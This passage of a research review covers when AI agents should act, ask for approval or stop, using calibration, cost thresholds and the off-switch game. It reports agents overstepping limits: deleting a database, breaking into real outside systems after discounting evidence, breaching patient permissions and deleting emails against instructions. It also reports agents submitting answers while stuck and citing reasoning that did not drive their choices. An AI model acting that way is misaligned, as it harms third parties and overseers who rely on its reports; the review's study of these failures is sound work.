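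So a retailer can't rely on a method's published score and would have to test the method on its own agent's refunds. Newer models may do better, but a more capable model isn't necessarily better at estimating how likely it is to be right. Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 research questions to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini answered more of them correctly (72% against 66%) but had nearly twice the calibration error (0.25 against 0.13).

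### From one step to a whole task

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and fails the task if it gets any of them wrong. If errors are independent, its chance of success is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Errors in a single run are rarely independent, because each step builds on earlier ones. Consider an agent that takes 20 steps, each of which goes wrong in 1% of runs. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, the agent succeeds 99% of the time. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, it succeeds 80% of the time. Confidence of 99% at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases and anywhere in between, so it isn't enough to work out how often the whole run succeeds.

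Lin and colleagues prove the general point with two steps. If the steps are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When an agent must get two steps right and each is right half the time, the chance that both succeed is ¼ + ρ/4, where ρ is the correlation between their successes. The agent succeeds half the time if the steps always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1), and never succeeds if exactly one step works each time (ρ = −1). Multiplying the two 50% confidence figures gives 25% in both cases.

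In practice, errors seem to cluster. When Qwen3.5-9B did the household tasks, multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without an error, but 62% did. That prediction used measured accuracy. An agent has only its own confidence, and multiplying that compounds any overconfidence. If each step is really right 97% of the time, 20 independent steps all succeed only 54% of the time. On chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where they could separate the causes, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the error as the links between steps did. Multiplication also fails when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes, because a wrong step then needn't ruin the task.

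*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far. This avoids having to multiply confidences across steps, or to decide whether a particular step was "correct" when several would have worked.

A score for the whole task can still look better than it is, because failing runs tend to last longer. Matsnev replaced the real confidence figures from GPT-5.1's household runs with random numbers and combined them by a rule that tends to give longer runs lower scores. The random numbers predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, about as well as the real ones (0.90 to 0.96). In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, counting the steps taken so far gave an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.53 for the model's own forecast. But on the research questions, where most runs were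 short, Gemini's forecasts were more accurate than the step count. Anyone selling a confidence score should have to show that it predicts better than the step count does.

### Scores that come too late

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, issues the refund, emails the customer and closes the ticket. A low score at the last step may prompt the retailer to look into the case, but the money has already gone. At PocketOS, a score at the end of the run would have come after the deletion. Bouchard and Chauhan computed all their scores on finished runs, and they acknowledge that their results don't show whether acting on a score during a run would prevent harm.

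Agents also tend to go wrong early and confidently. In the household runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models reported about 85% confidence in that action. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but at most one in ten succeeded, because recovering had used up too many of the 50 steps allowed. A business task may have no step limit, but some of its steps may be irreversible.

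Confidence gets less reliable as a run goes on. On the research questions, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. This is partly because runs on easy questions finish early, so most runs that reach a sixth step are going badly, and the model's confidence doesn't fall enough to reflect this. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during most runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

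Some results are more encouraging. When Ma and colleagues scored only the opening part of each run, RUPA still predicted failure better than the methods it was compared with. The estimates that Kaddour's models made before starting were no worse than their later ones. This is useful because only an early estimate can stop an early mistake. But researchers have few ways to test early estimates, since only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues reviewed evaluate every turn of a run.

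### Which doubts the scores capture

Nearly all of these studies measure whether an agent can predict success on a task that someone else has specified and authorised. They mostly capture doubt about the facts and the agent's own competence, and leave out doubt about what the user wants, what the agent is authorised to do, and how far the effects of its actions extend.

Doubt about what the user wants is the easiest of these to add. An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and a single number doesn't show which. Matsnev therefore has the agent score its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in the action. The doubt score is 0 if the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask.

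Matsnev tested this with five models on household and online shopping tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. On average, the models correctly distinguished vague from complete requests in 68% of household tasks, up from 58% when they reported a single confidence figure. On shopping tasks the average rose from 32% to 49%, still no better than asking every time. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about one in ten of the vague shopping requests. Adding the second figure may also reduce task success, which fell on average from 28.6% to 27.0%, although a drop that small could be chance. The models stayed overconfident about their actions throughout, with calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.66 for GPT-5.1.

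Sometimes an agent can judge its uncertainty better by counting the possibilities than by estimating its confidence. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent may act only if every claim the action rests on meets one of three conditions: the agent's observations settle it, the user has resolved it, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. In the camera case, the order record lists two cameras, and nothing else the agent has seen settles which one the customer means. The agent can discover this by counting the cameras on the record, regardless of how confident it is.

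Doubt about authority is harder, because the agent's confidence may contain no information about it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of office agents, uses pairs of simulated workplaces that look identical to the agent at first, but an action is authorised in one and prohibited in the other, and only a particular record distinguishes them. Suppose one retailer lets its agent refund up to $500 and another requires a manager's approval above $200. Until the agent reads the policy, it has the same evidence in both shops, so any confidence score it computes will be the same too, apart from random variation. The agent can resolve this doubt by looking up the policy, but not through better calibration.

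Even then, the record may not settle the matter. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists instructions that state an outcome but leave its extent or stopping point unclear, and cases where a user's standing settings conflict with a new instruction. Asking the customer can't settle everything either, because confirming that they want the final-sale camera refunded doesn't give the agent permission to refund it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) treats missing authority as a separate reason to pause, distinct from missing details and facts the agent can't confirm. Similarly, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows uncertainty estimates as evidence for an authorisation decision but not as the decision itself.

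The scores also don't measure how far an action's effects reach. Most of these benchmarks mark each run as a success or a failure and count all failures the same. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. An agent could be 90% confident in both cases and perfectly calibrated, but that figure wouldn't describe what happens in the other 10%. To estimate that, the agent would have to predict the consequences of a failure. The models that Wang and colleagues tested in rebuilt incidents often failed to do this unless someone spelled the consequences out. None of the studies here that measured confidence asked an agent to estimate how much damage a mistake would do.

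## When should an agent act, ask or stop, and do agents do so?

To decide whether to ask about a refund it is 90% sure of, the refund agent also needs to know the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking. Comparing these costs gives a specific threshold for escalation, which differs from the 85% that the retailer chose in the camera case.

### The break-even confidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model an agent that can either carry out its own decision or hand it to a person. Let p be the agent's probability of being right, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking. Acting correctly costs nothing, and the person always decides correctly. Acting then costs (1 − p)L on average and asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

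(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

In the refund case the threshold is 1 − 12/240, or 95%. An agent that is 90% sure should ask, because acting costs $24 on average and asking costs $12. At 97% it should pay the refund without asking, because acting then costs $7.20 on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is calibrated.

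The rule is much older than AI agents. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed that such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing whenever the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the loss from a rejection relative to the loss from an error. If correct answers carry no loss, the threshold is also 1 − c/L.

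Chow's machine only declined to answer. Later research, on learning to defer, adds the person who receives the rejected case. Developers train the machine together with its rule for handing over cases, so that it learns to keep those it handles better than the person does.

### What a biased estimate costs

If the agent always overstates its chance of being right by 10 points, a 95% threshold lets it act when the real chance is only 85%. It will then pay a refund with an 86% chance of being right, at an average cost of $33.60, when asking would have cost $12. If it always understates its chance by 10 points, it never reports more than 90%, so it asks about every refund, including those that are almost certainly due.

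DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. In a single case, though, a needless question wastes at most $12, while a mistake that a question would have prevented costs $240.

Shaikh (2026) shows in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that an agent using the break-even threshold incurs an average extra cost of at most L times the average gap between its estimate and the probability its evidence supports. If the average gap is 10 percentage points, the extra cost averages at most $24 a refund.

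Calibration alone doesn't make an agent cheap to run, though. With a 95% threshold and a perfect reviewer, the costs of the three agents compared earlier differ widely:

| Agent | What it does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, 80% on every refund | Asks about all 1,000 | $12,000 |
| B, 99% on right refunds and 95% on wrong ones | Acts on all 1,000 and makes 200 mistakes | $48,000 |
| B after relabelling, 100% and 0% | Asks about the 200 wrong ones | $2,400 |
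| C, 95% on half and 65% on half | Acts on 500 with 25 mistakes, asks about 500 | $12,000 |

A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but neither is cheaper than sending every refund to the reviewer. For C, acting on the 95% group costs the same as asking about it. B, which perfectly separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, is by far the cheapest after relabelling. Shaikh therefore recommends judging an agent by its Brier score, the average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes. This score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

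The worst errors come when the agent is confidently wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases produce the same signals as successful ones. The agent then handed over fewer cases (37%, down from 47%), even though its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

A real reviewer makes mistakes too. If the reviewer is right with probability h, asking costs c plus the average cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, (1 − h)L. The agent should ask when

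c + (1 − h)L < (1 − p)L, which is the same as p < h − c/L

Shaikh derives this threshold for an agent that hands over to a stronger model, but the same arithmetic applies when it hands over to a person. The results below are for the refund case when the agent is 90% sure and acting costs $24 on average.

| Reviewer is right | Average cost of asking | Threshold | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
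| 100% of the time | $12.00 | 95% | Ask |
| 97% of the time | $19.20 | 92% | Ask |
| 93% of the time | $28.80 | 88% | Act |

In the last row, the agent makes the decision itself even though the reviewer would be slightly more likely to get it right. The reviewer's extra three points of accuracy save $7.20 on average, but asking costs $12. For an agent that is 90% sure, asking saves money on average only if the reviewer is right more than 95% of the time.

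The threshold depends on h, the reviewer's accuracy on the refunds that the agent sends, which are likely to be harder than most. A retailer that measures its reviewers on ordinary refunds will overestimate h and send them too many refunds. A reviewer who always follows the agent's recommendation is right only as often as the agent, so the $12 buys nothing. The retailer therefore needs to measure whether human approval adds much in practice before it can set the threshold.

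When nobody is available to ask, the agent has to choose between acting and stopping. If the reviewer has gone home, holding the request until morning might add $3 of delay to the $12 review. That total of $15 is still less than the $24 cost of acting. But stopping could be worse than continuing if the agent has cancelled a customer's old booking and not yet made the new one. It therefore makes sense to decide whether to stop before starting a sequence that is harmful to leave half done.

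### Checking before asking

An agent can also look for more evidence, a cheaper option that the basic rule leaves out. Suppose the agent has 90% confidence in each of 1,000 refunds, so 900 are due and 100 are not. A $2 search of the courier's records comes back clean for 95% of the refunds that are due and flags 80% of those that aren't.

The search clears 875 refunds, of which 855 are due. The agent is now 97.7% sure that each of these is due and pays them all, losing $4,800 on the 20 mistakes. It is only 36% sure that each of the 125 flagged refunds is due, and asking about them costs $1,500. The searches cost another $2,000, so the total is $8,300, or $8.30 a refund. Asking about every refund would cost $12 a refund, and acting on every refund would cost $24.

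On average the search leaves the agent's confidence at 90%, but it saves money because it separates the refunds the agent can safely pay from those it should ask about. Shaikh compares this to an option on a share, which can be valuable even if nobody expects the share price to rise.

An agent can repeat this reasoning at every step of its work. Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which one decides when to stop gathering evidence and commit. If b is the agent's current chance of success, k the cost of one more step and b′ its chance of success after that step, the lowest expected cost from step t onwards is

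V(t, b) = min{ c + (1 − h)L, k + E[V(t + 1, b′)] }

The first term is the loss from handing over now, and the second is the loss from carrying on, allowing for a possible handover later. Working backwards from the last step gives a handover threshold for every step.

In a 40-step simulation, this policy handed over 40% of cases and got 96.0% right. A simpler rule, which compared only handing over now with finishing the job alone, handed over 62% of cases at the first step. Its simulated cost was higher, and it got 93.4% right. The simulation only shows that the policy works when its assumptions hold. Shaikh also tested self-escalation on real coding models and confirmed two of three predictions, but that test used one fixed threshold, not the full optimal-stopping policy.

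In the simulation, nothing irreversible happens until the final answer, so continuing always means learning more. But a refund agent's next step may be the payment itself. The comparison is useful only while the agent's remaining steps are reversible, such as searches and drafts.

An agent may also be able to turn to a stronger model instead of a person. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model operates a computer and hands over to Claude Opus 5 when the small model seems likely to fail. To judge this, the system compares the small model's internal state with its states in past successes and failures. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this method beat random handovers by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points at the same handover rate. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the pair completed 73.7% of tasks, against 72.9% for Claude Opus 5 alone,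 and cost 19% less.

LEASH doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because its operator chooses what share of tasks to hand over and the system picks the ones that look riskiest. A retailer whose reviewers can handle only 50 requests a day could use the same approach, but its threshold would depend on staffing rather than on what mistakes cost. A stronger model also can't replace a person when the agent is unsure whether it has permission or what the customer meant.

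### Who sets the price of a mistake?

The formula takes the $240 as given, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. How hard the mistake is to undo can matter more than the sum involved. If the retailer could reverse a wrong refund for $40 in staff time, the threshold would fall to 70%. If an agent were about to delete a database worth $1.2 million and a question still cost $12, the threshold would be 99.999%.

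Nobody could establish that an agent's confidence is accurate at that level, because it would take about 300,000 deletions without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below one in 100,000. An average is also a poor guide when the loss can happen only once. A retailer that decides thousands of refunds will pay roughly the average cost, but a small company that loses its only database may not stay in business long enough for its losses to average out.

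The formula also ignores who bears the cost. A refund paid by mistake costs the retailer $240, whereas a refund wrongly refused costs the customer $240. If half the agent's mistakes were refusals and the retailer counted only its own losses, it would calculate the average cost of a mistake as $120. The threshold would then fall to 90%, so the agent could decide our refund without asking, and the retailer would spend less on reviews.

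Some parts of the cost ratio, such as the reviewer's wages, are on record. Others are value judgements about which risks are acceptable and for whom, such as how much a customer's loss should count against the retailer's, or how much weight to give a week's delay for someone who needs the money for rent. The accountable person should make these judgements, because that person will have to defend them if a customer complains.

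An agent might infer the ratio from the company's past decisions, perhaps more consistently than a manager who picks a number, and this could be a useful starting point. But past decisions may reflect habits that nobody would defend openly, and the agent can't be held accountable for adopting them. The accountable person can at least check what a threshold implies. If a question costs $12, a threshold of 85% makes sense only if a mistake costs $80, so a manager who believes a mistake costs $240 should not approve that threshold.

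### Thresholds that nobody chose

If nobody sets the ratio, an agent still behaves as though it had one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in eight models from four families. Using records of real human decisions, they had the models predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer.

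Each model first made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. The prompt included a hint about how accurate a prediction of that kind was likely to be, for example that a lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column of the table applies the rule in reverse to show how much worse a mistake would have to be than a question for that threshold to be right.

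| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stays above half even when the prediction is certain to be right. The prompts in this part of the experiment gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But they differ so much that a retailer could change its policy on risk just by changing its model. In the refund case, a mistake costs 20 times as much as a question, but GPT-5-mini behaves as if it cost only twice as much. Caution doesn't consistently increase or decrease with model size, since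 the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious.

The researchers also estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy. They removed the hint, measured how often the model escalated, and found the hint that would have produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect and assumes that a model escalates only because it doubts its accuracy. Averages could also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for some loans and up to 27 points too high for some comments.

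Models' overconfidence didn't predict their threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still escalated most of the time, while GPT-5-mini was often underconfident but still acted. A retailer would need to test both a model's confidence and its threshold.

The researchers then told models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted how often the models followed this rule.

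| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight when it had the stated costs and could reason at length, although the problem can be solved with one line of arithmetic.

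Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, fixed the arithmetic. After training on worked calculations, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. But it was taking the figure for its own accuracy from the hint. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most, its score fell to between 48% and 68%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy, and a deployed agent often has no such hint.

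### What newer models do

These are not the newest models, and later tests show that agents have become much more willing to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes 300 programming and database tasks and removes, blurs or contradicts three to five essential details in each. The agent can't guess these details, and usually discovers the gaps only after starting work. It can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about a real gap.

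In April 2026, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the details at the start, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for missing details. GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one class of failures it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to ask broad questions that didn't target the missing details.

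As of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with a score of 80, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77. GPT-6 Astra scores 65, and GPT-5.4, one of the original four models, scores 10. The ranking gives Claude Opus 4.6 a higher score than the April paper did, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gain within the ranking is too large for that discrepancy to explain.

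A high score doesn't show that an agent asks at the right times, because every task contains something to ask about and the agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available. An agent that always asked could do well here but ask many needless questions at work, where most requests may be clear. Trinh and colleagues also report a second measure that penalises irrelevant questions, but neither measure includes tasks that need no question.

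The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which improved its results on both kinds of task. The training gave it 0.3 points for a useful question and deducted 0.1 for a useless one. Counting those points alone, a question is worth asking if it is more than 25% likely to be useful. That threshold may be reasonable, but it depends on how the developer weighted useless questions against useful ones.

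Skill at asking also doesn't carry over reliably from one setting to another. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in small teams where one teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters. A good agent keeps asking until the team has every relevant fact. Five flagship models passed 88% of these tests on average, and open-weight models passed 30%. Grok 4.7, which ranks third on HiL-Bench with a score of 76, passed only 24%. The retailer would learn little about its refund agent from either score alone.

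Agents can also fail by promising something instead of admitting that they may not be able to do it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) reports that when users asked for reminders or other later help, small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses and GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly said that it couldn't commit, though it also graded its own replies.

Models perform less well when they lose points for checking. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a system to deploy and the option of inspecting safety evidence first. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. If every problem that an inspection finds would have caused a failure, inspecting saves an average of 150 points times the probability of a problem, compared with deploying uninspected.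 That is 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%, so an inspection that deducts 60 points is better than deploying uninspected only in the second case.

The models hardly behaved this way. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% raised the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. They responded much more to the price of inspecting and to how serious the possible problem was. For example, o3 inspected 15% of the time for negligible problems and 89% for serious ones. In a set of 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspecting was free and carried no further obligations. At a price of 60 points, the rate dropped to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8 and to between 18% and 33% for the others.

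Giving weight to severity is sensible, since the points didn't reflect it. But deployers should be concerned that the models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value, citing a probability that had little effect on those choices. An agent's statement that it has weighed the risk is therefore weak evidence that it used the threshold rule.

Agents also still handle doubts about permission poorly. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act for simulated patients, agents committed a breach in 29% of the runs in which they had read the relevant permission rule and in 39% of the runs in which they had not. Some booked care without the patient's agreement. An instruction to ask can also disappear during a long job, because software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent whose user had told it not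 to delete any email and to wait for confirmation. The summary omitted the instruction, and the agent deleted three messages.

### When agents stop at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available evidence on how often an agent asks questions in real use. The company analysed about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

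The most common reasons why the agent stopped were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these questions are about what the user wants or what the current situation is, and fewer are about authority. The fourth row describes what the PocketOS agent could have done when its credentials failed.

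Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as a planning mode may also prompt some of the stops. The sessions came from one company's product, mostly involved software, and were classified by Claude. The data record the questions Claude Code asked but not the ones it should have asked, so they can't show whether its threshold is too low.

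Such questions matter more as users stop checking every step. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention. But an interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible action. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool uses by customers' agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible.

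### When the agent explains the evidence away

The threshold rule assumes that an agent estimates a probability before deciding what to do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the decision seems to have influenced the estimate. Claude models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error they were on the real internet, and they broke into outside organisations' systems.

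In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have known better, researchers showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but discounted it during the task.

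The researchers also replayed the incident up to various points and questioned the model. At one point it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Across such exchanges, the model went back to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. Even a 5% chance that the target is real is a strong reason to pause. If asking costs $12, that chance justifies asking whenever the possible harm exceeds $240, and breaking into a stranger's systems can easily do more harm than that.

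Reminding the model which systems the exercise covered helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its turn, and in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. This suggests that an instruction to ask when in doubt works better just before a consequential action than at the start of a long job.

The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and at first drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, partly because it could reach the target from the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it became much less likely to proceed. The PocketOS agent also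 treated access as a sign of permission.

These incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents misjudge their situation, because the models had been instructed to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Claude Mythos 5.

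One remedy would be to have something other than the working agent judge the evidence. The copies that saw each result on its own did far better than the model did mid-task, although Kaddour and colleagues found second copies overconfident when they judged finished work. The judge's accuracy also depends on what it sees. Monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they read the model's reasoning and concluded from it that the surroundings were simulated. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account of a refund could be misled in the same way, and should at least be able to open the order record.

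## Which decisions should not rest on the agent's own confidence?

The threshold rule relies on the agent's estimates of how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that is confidently wrong will clear almost any threshold and act without asking. An agent that can't tell how much harm a mistake would do will use a threshold that is too low, so it will also act without asking.

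*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence could be used to decide when to escalate. The researchers gave five small open models 400 invented healthcare episodes in which the model had to answer, ask for a missing fact, decline, or escalate to a person. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 83% to 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. When the researchers tuned a policy that used confidence alone, it changed none of the five models' decisions.

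Rules about the situation worked better. They searched for phrases that signal contradictory records, missing information or dangerous symptoms. Combining these rules with confidence cut the share of missed escalations from 32–97%, depending on the model, to 12–24%. The rules alone scored at least as well as the combination. However, one of the researchers decided which episodes needed escalation, and no clinician checked those decisions.

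Agents also take little account of the stakes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other differs in one detail that makes going ahead a mistake. About half of the pairs involve changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, while the rest only ask for information. When they should have held back, the models did so in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that wouldn't, so they were no more careful when a mistake would have had lasting effects. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Models released since then may do better.

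Under a deference policy, an agent must leave certain kinds of decisions to someone else, however confident it is. For example, a retailer might require a manager's approval for every refund above $500. The agent then doesn't have to estimate the cost of a mistake, because the retailer did so when it wrote the rule.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theoretical case for deference. In the paper's model, a robot can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The robot aims only to benefit the human. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only probabilities for that value.

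Suppose the action is worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −300 with probability 0.2. A perfect judge approves it when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the two options are worth:

Acting: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

Deferring: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot, deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

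Human judges also make mistakes. If the judge blocks 45% of good actions and approves 45% of bad ones, deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.55 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.45 × 300 = 17, slightly less than acting. The break-even error rate is about 43%. Deferring to a judge with a 45% error rate can still be better than acting if the judge makes only one kind of error. For example, if the judge blocks 45% of good actions but catches every bad one, deferring is worth 44.

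The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. The refund agent's customer is a poor judge because a customer who wants the money would approve almost any refund. In the game, the person who decides is assumed to be the one whose interests count, so the retailer's agent should defer to someone who decides on the retailer's behalf.

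Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the action gets better, and E averages this over the robot's belief. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains most from deferring when it is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

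The formula also shows why this argument can't replace a deference policy. The robot defers only because of its own doubt, so an overconfident robot will defer too little. Suppose the robot in the example wrongly thinks the action is 99% likely to be good, and the judge errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 96 and deferring 93.9, so it acts, even though at the true odds acting is worth 20 and deferring 73. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's judgement is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The agents that most need correction may therefore see the least reason to accept it. A fixed rule avoids this problem because it doesn't let the agent choose whether to defer.

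The model has other simplifications: the robot loses nothing by asking, makes only one decision, and has no source of information except the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint in version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026. The last column of the table applies them to the refund agent.

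| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | Possible rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law | Ask about refunds above $500 |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments | Ask before paying into an account that doesn't match the order |
| Atypical behaviour | Using a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice the median length | Ask about a customer's third refund in a month |
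| User-defined limits | Purchases above an amount the user has chosen | Ask about all camera refunds, if the store manager wants to see them |

Ordinary software can apply all four refund rules without knowing how sure the agent is. But read literally, the second checkpoint would send every refund to a reviewer, at $12 per review, because IMDA counts payments as irreversible. Elsewhere the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more practical.

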